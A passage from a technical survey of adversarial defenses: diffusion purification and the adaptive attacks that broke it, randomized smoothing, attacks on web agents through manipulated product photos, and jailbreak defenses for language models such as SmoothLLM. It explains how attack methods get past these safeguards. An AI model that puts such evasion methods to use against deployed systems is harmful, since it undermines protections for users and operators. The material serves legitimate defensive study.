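| Trained on StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

Each of the first three classifiers did much worse on at least one attack it had not been trained on. The one trained on StAdv failed almost completely against the other two. Perceptual adversarial training, which was designed for unseen attacks, performed more evenly across attacks but did worse on each one than the classifier trained on it. DiffPure had the highest figure in every column, using the same t* of 0.125 throughout and no training on any of the attacks.

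Later tests sharply revised some of these 2022 claims. Lee and Kim's stronger attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy under attack from 70.6% to 46.8%, well below that of the adversarially trained classifier, although their result was close to the original when the limit was on the perturbation's total length.

Even the original figures show how much an attacker gains by knowing about the purifier. When Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack against the classifier alone, the unprotected classifier got none of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures right. Purifying those pictures first raised accuracy to 89.6%, about the same as on unaltered pictures. Accuracy fell to 70.6% when the attack targeted the whole system, including the purifier.

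They also attacked the map alone, by searching for pictures that the diffusion model would change as much as possible. Accuracy was 85.0% under this attack, compared with 75.9% when the same method attacked the diffusion model and classifier together. A large change to the picture is harmful only if it affects the label, so an attacker does better by targeting the label directly.

Nie and colleagues also combined purification with adversarial training by giving purified images to an adversarially trained classifier. The combination was more robust than either defense alone. It improved on purification alone by more for attacks that limit the total length of the change to the image, where adversarial training alone was about as good as DiffPure.

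### Time and color

DiffPure is slow because it runs a large neural network at every step of the reverse process. On a single graphics processor, classifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 0.055 seconds without purification and 10.56 seconds with t* = 0.1, about 190 times as long. An ImageNet picture took 0.062 seconds without purification and 17.14 seconds at the setting Nie and colleagues used. The time grows in proportion to t*, so adding stronger noise takes more computation, and it also erases more of the picture.

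A delay of ten seconds might be acceptable for someone checking uploaded photographs, but not for the camera of a moving car. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit real-time tasks and suggest faster ways of running diffusion models. Yuezhang and Wei mention a later design that purifies a picture in a single denoising step and reportedly stays robust. But a faster purifier also speeds up attacks, because an attacker has to run it many times to find an alteration that works.

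The other weakness Nie and colleagues acknowledge is that DiffPure can't defend against color-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to an image's colors. They give no measurements, but the calculation for CIFAR-10 suggests one reason. Suppose an attacker raises all 1,024 red values in a picture by 5% of their range. This slight tint has a total length of more than 9 standard deviations of the noise at t* = 0.1, so it survives the noising. The denoiser is then unlikely to remove it, because a photograph with a reddish tint is still an ordinary photograph.

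The same problem affects any attack that looks natural or uses a real object. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that insert a visible patch into a picture, and others that alter a physical object or shine light on it before anyone photographs it. DiffPure's theory assumes that an attack consists of small local details, which noise can cover. A printed sticker on a road sign is large enough to survive moderate noise, and a faithful purifier should keep it because it is part of the scene.

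## How adaptive attacks defeat purification

Stickers and natural-looking changes can get past a purifier, and so can faint patterns if the attacker accounts for the purifier when searching for them. Early defenses that transformed images failed in this way. Their designers tested five transformations, including JPEG compression and rebuilding a picture from small patches of clean pictures, and reported that the strongest kept an ImageNet classifier above 60% accuracy under attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the transformations and the classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%. On 1,000 random pictures, the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in advance every time. Their alterations were no larger than the smallest the designers had considered.

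The designers had tried white-box attacks themselves and thought these failed largely because an attacker can't know which random choices the defense will make. Athalye and colleagues succeeded knowing only the probabilities of those choices.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, including input transformations. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. Such defenses leave the attacker without a usable gradient, so standard gradient-based attacks fail even when damaging inputs exist. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

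### Three tools for finding an attack

The basic tool is gradient descent through the whole pipeline. The attacker computes how a small change to each pixel value would affect the loss L, a number that is high when the classifier gives the true label y a low probability. The attacker then moves every pixel value a small step α in the harmful direction, brings any value that has gone too far back within the allowed limit, and repeats:

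x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(F(T(x)), y))).

This version is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. PGD works directly when every operation in the map T and the classifier F is smooth.

JPEG compression isn't smooth, because it rounds numbers. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded values as they were, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this problem. The attacker runs the real map forwards, but computes the gradient as if the map had been a smooth function that does roughly the same thing. A purifier should return a picture close to its input, so the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing. The attacker then takes the classifier's gradient at the purified picture and applies it to the original:

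∇ₓ F(T(x)) ≈ ∇F(z), evaluated at z = T(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, but the attack still makes progress over many steps. The attacker has to use the real map in the forward direction. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, the attack became far weaker or failed.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles maps that make random choices. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker works on the average loss over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

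∇ₓ E[L(F(T(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(F(T(x)), y)],

so the attacker can run the map several times at each step and average the results. One of the 2018 defenses resized each picture at random and placed it at random in a larger frame. Its designers called an attack over many more of these random choices "computationally impossible". With EOT, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

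The same tools defeated the early generative purifiers. PixelDefend reported 46% accuracy under attack and argued that the whole system could not be attacked because gradients vanish in its long computation. BPDA needs no gradient through that computation, and it reduced accuracy to the 9% mentioned earlier.

Defense-GAN held up better because its purifier was inexact. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified pictures of digits that its generative model could itself produce. A perfect purifier would have returned these pictures unchanged, but the real one often altered them enough to make the attack fail, so the best attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Even if a classifier gets very few natural-looking pictures wrong, an attacker can search for those, so coverage requires the purifier's outputs to occur with the right frequencies as well as look natural.

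### Better gradients against DiffPure

DiffPure was harder to attack because its computation is so long. A program normally stores every intermediate result to compute a gradient, and DiffPure runs a large network about 100 times for one small picture. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. The result is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how accurately the program solves the equation.

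Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can differentiate directly through a short version of the purifier and then test the resulting picture on the full version. They ran PGD for 200 steps with 20 random draws per step on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures, and repeated the test five times. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% under attack with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients.

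The choice of attack also mattered. In the same study, AutoAttack left DiffPure at 63.6% and BPDA left it at 81.5%. BPDA's stand-in works for a map that barely changes the picture, but DiffPure moves pictures further from the original than the attack does. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, scored 75.6% under BPDA and 24.1% under the surrogate attack. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT, and direct gradients where memory allows.

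We can use the error bound to measure coverage from this result. DiffPure misclassified about 11% of unaltered pictures and 53% of attacked ones, so η must average at least 0.42 on the attacked pictures.

### Why one trial understates the risk

Evaluators of DiffPure usually purified each finished attack once and recorded whether the classifier was right. But the purifier draws new noise every time, so an attacker who fails can send the same picture again. Suppose that each try independently succeeds with probability 5%. Over ten tries, the chance of at least one success is

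1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Testing each attacked picture once can't show whether a system fails occasionally on every picture or every time on a few. A system that fails 5% of the time on every picture scores about 95% on such a test, and so does one that always fails on 5% of the pictures and never on the rest. If an attacker can try each picture ten times, the first system's score falls to about 60%, while the second's stays at 95%.

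In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested defenses by submitting the same picture repeatedly. They also argued that plain EOT can mislead an attacker, because only some random purifications of a picture are easy to exploit, and averaging over all of them mixes useful directions with useless ones. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable purifications and takes 10 to 30 steps. According to figures in *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 22.7% when a single error in ten purifications counted as a failure.

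The limit of ten represents a service, such as a login page, that blocks a user after several failed attempts. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spam filter has no such limit, so a spammer can try as often as they like.

### Correcting the gradients again

Kassis and colleagues then found mistakes in the code behind earlier attacks. To save memory, researchers often use checkpointing, in which the program stores only the picture after each denoising step and recomputes the rest while computing the gradient backwards. The gradient is correct only if the recomputation matches the original run. In some programs, rounding probably caused the network to run at slightly different time settings during recomputation. Others averaged too few random draws, which made the gradient noisy, and the DiffHammer code implemented Lee and Kim's surrogate incorrectly.

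With corrected gradients, the DiffHammer attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.2%, compared with 22.7% without the correction. AutoAttack, which was not adapted to diffusion models, reduced it to 17.2%, or 44 of the 256 CIFAR-10 pictures in the test. Kassis and colleagues attribute the gap between the two attacks to chance and conclude that specialized attacks are unnecessary. The gap is 18 pictures, which is rather a lot for chance. However, DiffHammer did worse than AutoAttack against GDMP when the system took a majority vote, so its advantage is not consistent.

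For the worst-of-ten count, the experimenters purified the picture ten times after every step of the attack and stopped at the first error, so an attack of 100 steps could have up to 1,000 chances to succeed. Liu and colleagues had used a milder count, purifying only the finished picture, 20 times. Under that count, an attack using corrected gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 30.9% with a smaller classifier. Accuracy on unaltered pictures is 89.1% under the worst-of-ten count, so the counting alone doesn't explain the low figures.

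A defender can respond by purifying each picture several times and taking the most common label. An attack then has to cause the classifier to mislabel more than half of the copies instead of just one. With ten copies, voting raised DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack from 17.2% to 39.5%. On ImageNet, with eight copies and changes limited to 4/255 per pixel value, voting raised it from 12.1% to 29.7%.

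The table shows how the figure for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 changed. Every row except the last allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. For the tests in the table, Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than the one in the first two rows.

| Evaluation | Attack | When the defense fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One trial is wrong | 70.6% |
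| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | One trial is wrong | 46.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer | Any of ten is wrong | 22.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Any of ten is wrong | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | The majority of ten is wrong | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Low-frequency | The majority of 128 is wrong | 3.1% |

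### Low-frequency changes

The attack in the last row, which Kassis and colleagues adapted from a method for removing watermarks, spreads its changes smoothly over neighboring pixels. Ordinary attacks alter each pixel without regard to its neighbors, which produces fine speckle that the purifier's noise can partly cover. The adapted attack passes the picture through a chain of filters, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The attacker chooses a separate set of weights for every pixel, using gradients through the purifier and classifier to find the weights that do the most harm.

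Under majority voting, this left DiffPure with 2.7% or 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the classifier, and 0% on ImageNet with each of three classifiers. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier did not help, and accuracy was 0.8%.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because the attack didn't limit the change to each pixel value. It kept LPIPS, a neural network's measure of how different two pictures look to people, below 0.05. Earlier studies had found changes below that threshold hard to notice. The main attraction of a map is that it should handle attacks its builders did not foresee, so a new kind of subtle change is a fair test, even if it broke the rules under which Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure. The result also fits the earlier calculation for a slight red tint, which survives the noise because its small changes all point the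 same way.

### Does the attack steer the purifier?

Kassis and colleagues describe, in a theorem, how an attack through the whole pipeline takes control of a diffusion purifier and makes it generate harmful pictures. They reject defenders' earlier argument that the purifier draws its output from the distribution of natural pictures and that an attacker can therefore at most hope to get something past it.

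The core of the proof is short. Let p(u | x) be the probability density with which the purifier turns input x into picture u, and let w(u) be the probability that the classifier labels u wrongly. The system fails on x with probability

Q(x) = ∫ w(u) p(u | x) du.

The attacker can change x but not the classifier, and w(u) doesn't depend on x. The gradient is therefore

∇Q(x) = ∫ w(u) ∇ₓ p(u | x) du.

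An attacker can raise the failure rate only by making the purifier more likely to produce images the classifier gets wrong. The proof then expresses the purifier's output as a function of the input x and the purifier's random noise, and shows that the gradient of the failure rate equals the average that expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates. The estimate converges to the true value as the number of random draws grows.

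A standard attack with correct gradients pushes the purifier's outputs in the most harmful direction, so a defender can't treat the purifier as a fixed filter outside the attack. Even a perfectly trained purifier returns natural images near its input more often than distant ones, so an attacker can influence the output by changing the input.

The evidence that DiffPure is weak comes from the experiments, because the theorem doesn't show how far the outputs can move or that steps along the gradient will find a damaging picture within the allowed limit. The theorem's derivation holds for any smooth random map, including a secure one. If a map's output depended only on the picture's meaning, ∇Q would be zero for every change that keeps the meaning, and the attacker would have no gradient to follow. The attack also changes only the purifier's input and leaves the network's weights the same, so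 the statement that it "modifies" the purifier's parameters isn't literally true.

The proof also doesn't establish what the harmful outputs look like. They could be unnatural pictures, which would be a failure of coverage, or natural pictures of some other object, which would be a failure of preservation. Better training of the diffusion model might help with the first but not the second.

### Purifiers that contain their own optimization

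After their attack, Lee and Kim proposed a defense that purifies the picture several times with gradually changing amounts of noise. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim tested it only against the attack that had broken its predecessor. In a small test with changes of up to 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced its accuracy to about 20%.

Many newer purifiers adjust the picture by gradient descent instead of running a fixed denoising process. They choose a score G that is low for natural pictures and repeatedly apply

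z ← z − s · ∇G(z),

where z is the current picture and s is the step size. To attack this, one needs to know how the step itself reacts to a change in the input, which requires the derivative of a gradient. Common machine-learning software leaves that second derivative out unless the programmer asks for it. The program then treats ∇G(z) as a constant, and the attack misses the purifier's reaction entirely.

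This omission has produced some of the largest errors in the field. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoiser. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.7% accuracy under attack. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and measured 2.7% when a single failure among 128 purifications counted against the defense, and 25.8% under a majority vote. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) found the same mistake in the tests of CLIPure, whose better version fell from a reported 91.1% to 0%.

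TARO, their own purifier, is also of this kind. At each step, it runs a denoiser on the picture at two or three noise levels and moves the picture toward a weighted combination of the outputs. The high-noise output has lost most of the attack but also much of the detail, which the low-noise output keeps. In the main test, on CIFAR-10, TARO was 88.6% accurate under an attack limited to 8/255. That attack used an approximate gradient that covers only one step of the purifier.

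Wesego and Rooshenas also ran AutoAttack through the full purification on 128 images. The accuracy of the two-level version of TARO fell from 88.3% to 71.1%, while a hybrid version kept 87.5%, give or take about 6 points. In a low-frequency attack on 64 images, repeated three times, the hybrid kept 90.1% accuracy, while a version of DiffPure fell to 0%. These attacks did target the new defense, and the low-frequency result is the best response so far to DiffBreak.

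There are reasons for caution besides the small samples. The fuller attack is not clearly the stronger one, since an older purifier, Score-Opt-O, scored 74.2% against it and 65.0% against the approximate attack. The hybrid also contains a network trained on examples of attacks, so it loses some of the independence from known attacks that makes a map attractive. It used different step sizes and noise levels against PGD than against low-frequency changes, although a defender wouldn't know which was coming. When the attack was limited by the total length of the change instead of per pixel, plain TARO fell to about 69% and needed an extra term in its objective to recover.

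*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that hides patches of a picture and reconstructs them from the rest. Attacks make the reconstruction worse, so the purifier changes the picture until the model reconstructs it well. Against 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws per step, the best version averaged 62.1% accuracy over five runs on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures. DiffPure, with a larger classifier, scored 42.2% in the same comparison.

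This attack used exact gradients, which may not suit the defense. Each purification step changes every pixel by a fixed amount, in a direction set by the gradient's sign. The sign function is flat except at zero, so its exact derivative doesn't show how the purifier will react. An attacker would do better to replace it with a smooth function in the backward pass, as in BPDA. Dou and colleagues also report 75.8% under AutoAttack, well above the 63.4% of the best adversarially trained classifier in their comparison. The purifier loses this advantage under PGD with EOT, which they describe as the more effective test of purifiers.

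### Realistic compression

Räber and colleagues studied defenses that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, and asked whether such a defense is harder to attack when the reconstruction looks realistic. Some compression models aim for a small average error, which leaves blurred areas. Others fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, so that the result looks like a real photograph.

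They tried several adaptive attacks, including BPDA with a neural network they had trained to imitate the compressor. Against a compressor called Hyperprior, PGD with the compressor's own gradients left accuracy at 78.8%, practically the same as without an attack, and it did no better with a much larger limit on the change to the input. Replacing the gradients with random numbers made hardly any difference. BPDA with the trained imitation reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

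The realistic compressors held up better. Against a ten-step attack with changes of up to 4/255, CRDR, a model with adjustable realism, kept 36.1% accuracy on ImageNet at the high setting and 16.2% at the low one. When Räber and colleagues increased the number of steps to 400 on the same 5,000 images, accuracy fell to 19.2% and 7.7%. Realism still helped, but accuracy at both settings was only about half of what it had been with ten steps.

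CRDR makes no random choices, so retrying the same picture doesn't help an attacker, but a picture that gets through once will always get through. It also needs little computation, about four times as much as classification alone. But it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 62.0% and made adversarially trained classifiers less robust. Every attack in the study limited how much each pixel could change, so the results don't show whether realism helps against low-frequency changes.

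### Screenshots read by web agents

AI agents that shop or browse for a user often work from screenshots, and sellers control their own product photos. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers in this setting in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. An agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B had to pick the requested product from five on a page. The attacker changed pixel values in the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent choose it. Changes of that size are visible, but people could still recognize the products.

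The first test used attackers who knew the agent's model but not the purifier. They prepared their photos to survive the compression and resizing common on websites. DC-4, a diffusion purifier that needs only four runs of its network, kept the agent right on 87.5% of 60 attacked pages. Simple transformations that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than DC-4 did, such as JPEG compression, kept it right on at most 40.0%. Diffusion purification was clearly useful against the sellers most likely to attempt this, who don't know what runs in front of the agent.

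The second test attacked through the purifier, using EOT and, where necessary, BPDA. DC-4 fell to 57.5%, and JPEG compression fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. A version of DC-4 with stronger noise over most of the page fell only from 89.2% to 80.8%, but it lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the original DC-4. With 60 pages, the uncertainty range for the 57.5% figure is 45% to 70%.

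Screenshots are also harder to preserve during purification than small photographs, because diffusion models usually work at a fixed size and shrinking a picture to fit destroys small text. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking the picture first lowered accuracy by 35.7 points, compared with 4.0 when Lin and colleagues purified overlapping tiles at full size.

They also tested a purifier that estimates how much noise each picture needs. Under the first kind of attack, the agent was right on 56.7% of pages with this purifier and on 75.0% with a fixed amount of noise that reduced performance on clean pages equally. The estimator is in effect a detector, and it missed the smooth changes because they resembled ordinary content, so it added too little noise.

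Lin and colleagues describe the diffusion purifiers' results under adaptive attack as upper bounds on real robustness. The attack ran for 60 steps with two random draws per step, compared with 200 steps and 20 draws in Lee and Kim's tests, so a longer attack with more draws might well succeed more often.

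## Adding noise to obtain a provable guarantee

DiffPure's measured accuracy fell each time researchers attacked it more carefully, and no experiment can rule out a better attack. Randomized smoothing instead provides a proof that covers every change to a picture up to a certain size, including changes nobody has thought of. Like DiffPure, which has no such proof, it adds Gaussian noise, but it classifies many noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common label.

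The map T adds the noise, and the hardened system F is a classifier f that its developers trained on noisy pictures with the correct labels. The noise is thus the known threat. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c),

where ε is the noise, with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe this as reducing an unsolved problem, robust classification, to ordinary supervised learning, which researchers largely know how to do.

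### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are two classes, and f gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives label A to every picture x + δ for which the length of δ is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius R grows as f becomes more consistent. With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the probability of the second most common label. The two-class formula is still safe to use, but it may give a smaller radius.

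The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits what the defender knows. An attack δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. The defender knows only that f labels a share p of the original cloud as A. To do the most damage, f should make its mistakes where the shifted cloud is densest compared with the original one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with label A on the side of the original picture and the wrong label beyond it. For that classifier, the share of the shifted cloud with label A is

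Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well.

The calculation uses only the length of δ, so the pattern of the change, the method the attacker used to find it and the attacker's access to the weights make no difference. The theorem also assumes nothing about f except p. Cohen and colleagues showed that the guarantee can't be improved without knowing more about f, because for any δ longer than the theorem allows, some classifier with the same p would change its answer.

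Suppose pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9. Then R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attack of length 0.5 would at worst reduce the share of copies labeled A from 90% to 61%, so A would still win the vote.

The earlier error bound gives a weaker guarantee for the same numbers. It adds the total variation distance between the two clouds, η, to the 10% error on the original cloud, and the sum stays below one half only for attacks shorter than 0.52. The theorem guarantees the label up to 0.64 because it uses the exact shape of the noise. In both calculations, the label is decided by vote, so the map only has to keep the correct label in the majority, and attacked and clean pictures can remain distinguishable.

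### Estimating the radius from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common label, then 100,000 more to calculate a lower limit for p at 99.9% confidence. If this limit is above one half, the program uses it in the formula for R. Otherwise, it abstains.

A certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a method with exact guarantees, argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for critical security uses, and that reducing the risk would take many more copies. But in the best case, when all n copies get the same label, the lower limit for p is α^(1/n), where α is the allowed risk of error. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million then only doubles the number of copies needed to reach the same limit.

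The number of copies also caps the radius. If 10,000 copies all agree, the lower limit for p is 0.9993, so R can't exceed about 3.2σ, however robust the classifier is.

A system that needs only a label, not a radius, can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture, was right 65% of the time, and abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker could make it abstain much more often by choosing a change within R that leaves the correct label with barely more than half of the copies. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out a wrong majority label.

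### How much the radius covers

According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of length 1 could alter one pixel by its full range, 100 pixels by 25/255 or 1,000 pixels by 8/255. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows changes of length up to 1.74. For the guarantee to reach that length with σ = 0.5, p would have to be about 0.99975, so f could mislabel only one noisy copy in 4,000. It would need this accuracy under noise about three times as strong, relative to the picture, as DiffPure used on CIFAR-10.

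Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a system both labels correctly and certifies to a given radius. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured the certified accuracy of diffusion-based smoothing on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 1.75, it was 7.3% with σ = 1 and zero with σ = 0.5, because using 10,000 noisy copies of each picture capped the radius at about 1.6 for the smaller σ. These figures are lower limits on accuracy under any attack within that radius, so they aren't directly comparable with DiffPure's accuracy under particular attacks.

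Larger pictures don't remove the difficulty. Cohen and colleagues showed that doubling a picture's width and height allows twice the noise and twice the radius, because the classifier can average neighboring pixels. But if every pixel value changes by a fixed amount, the length of the whole change also doubles. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius that most ImageNet experiments report.

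More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognize. In Sun and colleagues' test, σ = 0.25 gave 86.6% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures but no certificates at a radius of 1. Raising σ to 1 increased certified accuracy at that radius to 19.3% but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to 48.0%.

Sun and colleagues therefore let a second model choose σ for each picture. An attacker might try to fool that model, as happened with the web-agent purifier that estimated its own noise level, so they smooth the second model too and certify only the region in which neither the chosen σ nor the final label can change. Their method took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. It improved on an earlier method of choosing the noise for most radii, but on ImageNet a fixed σ of 0.5 gave higher certified accuracy at every radius from 0.5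 to 1.5.

### Removing the defender's own noise

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy pictures, so smoothing originally required training a new one. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun et al., 2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The denoiser has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, which is much easier than removing an attack of unknown form. The theorem still applies because f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

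Without a denoiser, a standard ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5. Salman and colleagues raised this to 33% with a denoiser trained using gradients through the classifier, and to 31% with one trained using substitute classifiers instead. Customers of a commercial image service can also use the second method, and Salman and colleagues used it to protect services run by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

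Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser and trained nothing themselves. They picked the time step that corresponds to noise of strength σ, scaled the noisy picture to match, and used the model to estimate the clean picture in one step instead of running the whole reverse process. Classifiers were more accurate on these one-step pictures than on those from the whole process, perhaps because each further step adds fresh noise and can destroy information about the original.

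The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at five radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, classifier trained on noise | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Salman and colleagues, specially trained denoiser | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion model | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, diffusion model and adapted classifier | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

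The last row comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), which showed that denoised pictures differ more from the clean ones as σ grows, and adapted the classifier to the denoised pictures. These are the best of the recent results, but they rest on only 100 pictures, so the 74% could plausibly be from about 65% to 82%. Part of the improvement since 2019 also comes from better classifiers and more training data. Carlini and colleagues' classifier was 88.6% accurate without a defense. With the defense at the setting they used for a radius of 0.5, it was 82.8% accurate on unaltered pictures.

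Denoising makes certification slower. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) measured 25.6 minutes per ImageNet picture for the diffusion method and 3.0 minutes for plain smoothing. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to handle the noise and classify in one pass. It used about 85 times less computation than Carlini and colleagues' method and had 5.3% higher certified accuracy on average. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing.

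### Changes that the distance doesn't measure well

Every certificate depends on a measure of distance that the defender chose in advance. The theorem guarantees protection against any form of attack, but only within the certified radius. Kassis and colleagues object that people may not notice changes well beyond that radius. The slight red tint discussed earlier has a length of 1.6, and moving a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a much longer change.

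Other kinds of noise give guarantees for other distances. Laplace or uniform noise can certify against changes whose total size, summed over all pixel values, stays below a limit. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) tries to certify changes in what a picture shows, using noise that follows the structure of the data instead of spreading equally in all directions. It reports each method's radius in that method's own geometry, so a larger radius doesn't necessarily mean broader protection. In each case, the defender still has to decide which changes count as small.

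### Random typing errors and a vote

Text has no natural equivalent of a small Gaussian change, but a defender can add random typing errors. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a prompt and alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each, by inserting random characters, replacing scattered ones or replacing a continuous stretch. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer is a successful jailbreak, because free-form answers can't be counted like labels. The system then returns an answer whose verdict matches the majority.

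Optimized gibberish suffixes are fragile, so this works well against them. Without a defense, such suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. When Robey and colleagues replaced scattered characters and used more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. With only two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, they fell to 13.9% and 3.1%. The defense was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes persuasive prompts in ordinary prose. It only halved the attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it reduced the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

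SmoothLLM also has a formula for the probability that it stops an attack, but the formula assumes that the attacker's suffix is k-unstable. Robey and colleagues use this term for a suffix that fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. The result depends heavily on k. In a prompt of 168 characters with 95 in the suffix, the average lengths for the attacks on Llama 2, changing 5% of the prompt alters 8 characters, usually four or five of them in the suffix. A single altered copy then defeats the attack about 99% of the time if k is 2, 50% if k is 5, and 1% if k is 8. With a vote over ten copies, the defense's success rates for the same values of k are nearly 100%, 62% and nearly 0%.

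A defender can measure p for an image classifier, but k depends on an attack the defender hasn't seen yet. An attacker who knows about the defense can look for a suffix that tolerates more errors and so has a larger k. The formula therefore describes how well the defense handles fragile attacks and gives no guarantee against unknown ones. Robey and colleagues mention a different approach, which runs a safety filter on substrings of the prompt. If the attacker has only added a suffix, one of the substrings is the original request, so a filter that catches the plain request will catch the attack. But the number of checks grows with the length of the prompt, and the filter may reject innocent prompts that contain an alarming phrase.

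Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on their defense. The defense has no usable gradient, so they optimized suffixes against a differentiable substitute that randomizes tokens instead of characters. These suffixes did no better than ordinary ones, but the substitute may have been a poor guide, as approximate gradients were for DiffPure. Later adaptive tests of language-model defenses have relied more on attacks in ordinary language, which don't need gradients. In Google's tests on Gemini, such attacks got through a paraphraser, and the few typing errors that Robey's defense adds disturb fluent prose less than a paraphrase does.

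*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* uses a defense that votes over rewrites of the prompt instead of copies with typing errors. The paper reports that this defense balanced safety and quality better than the others it tested. In later tests, described above, the defense did not help against story-based attacks.

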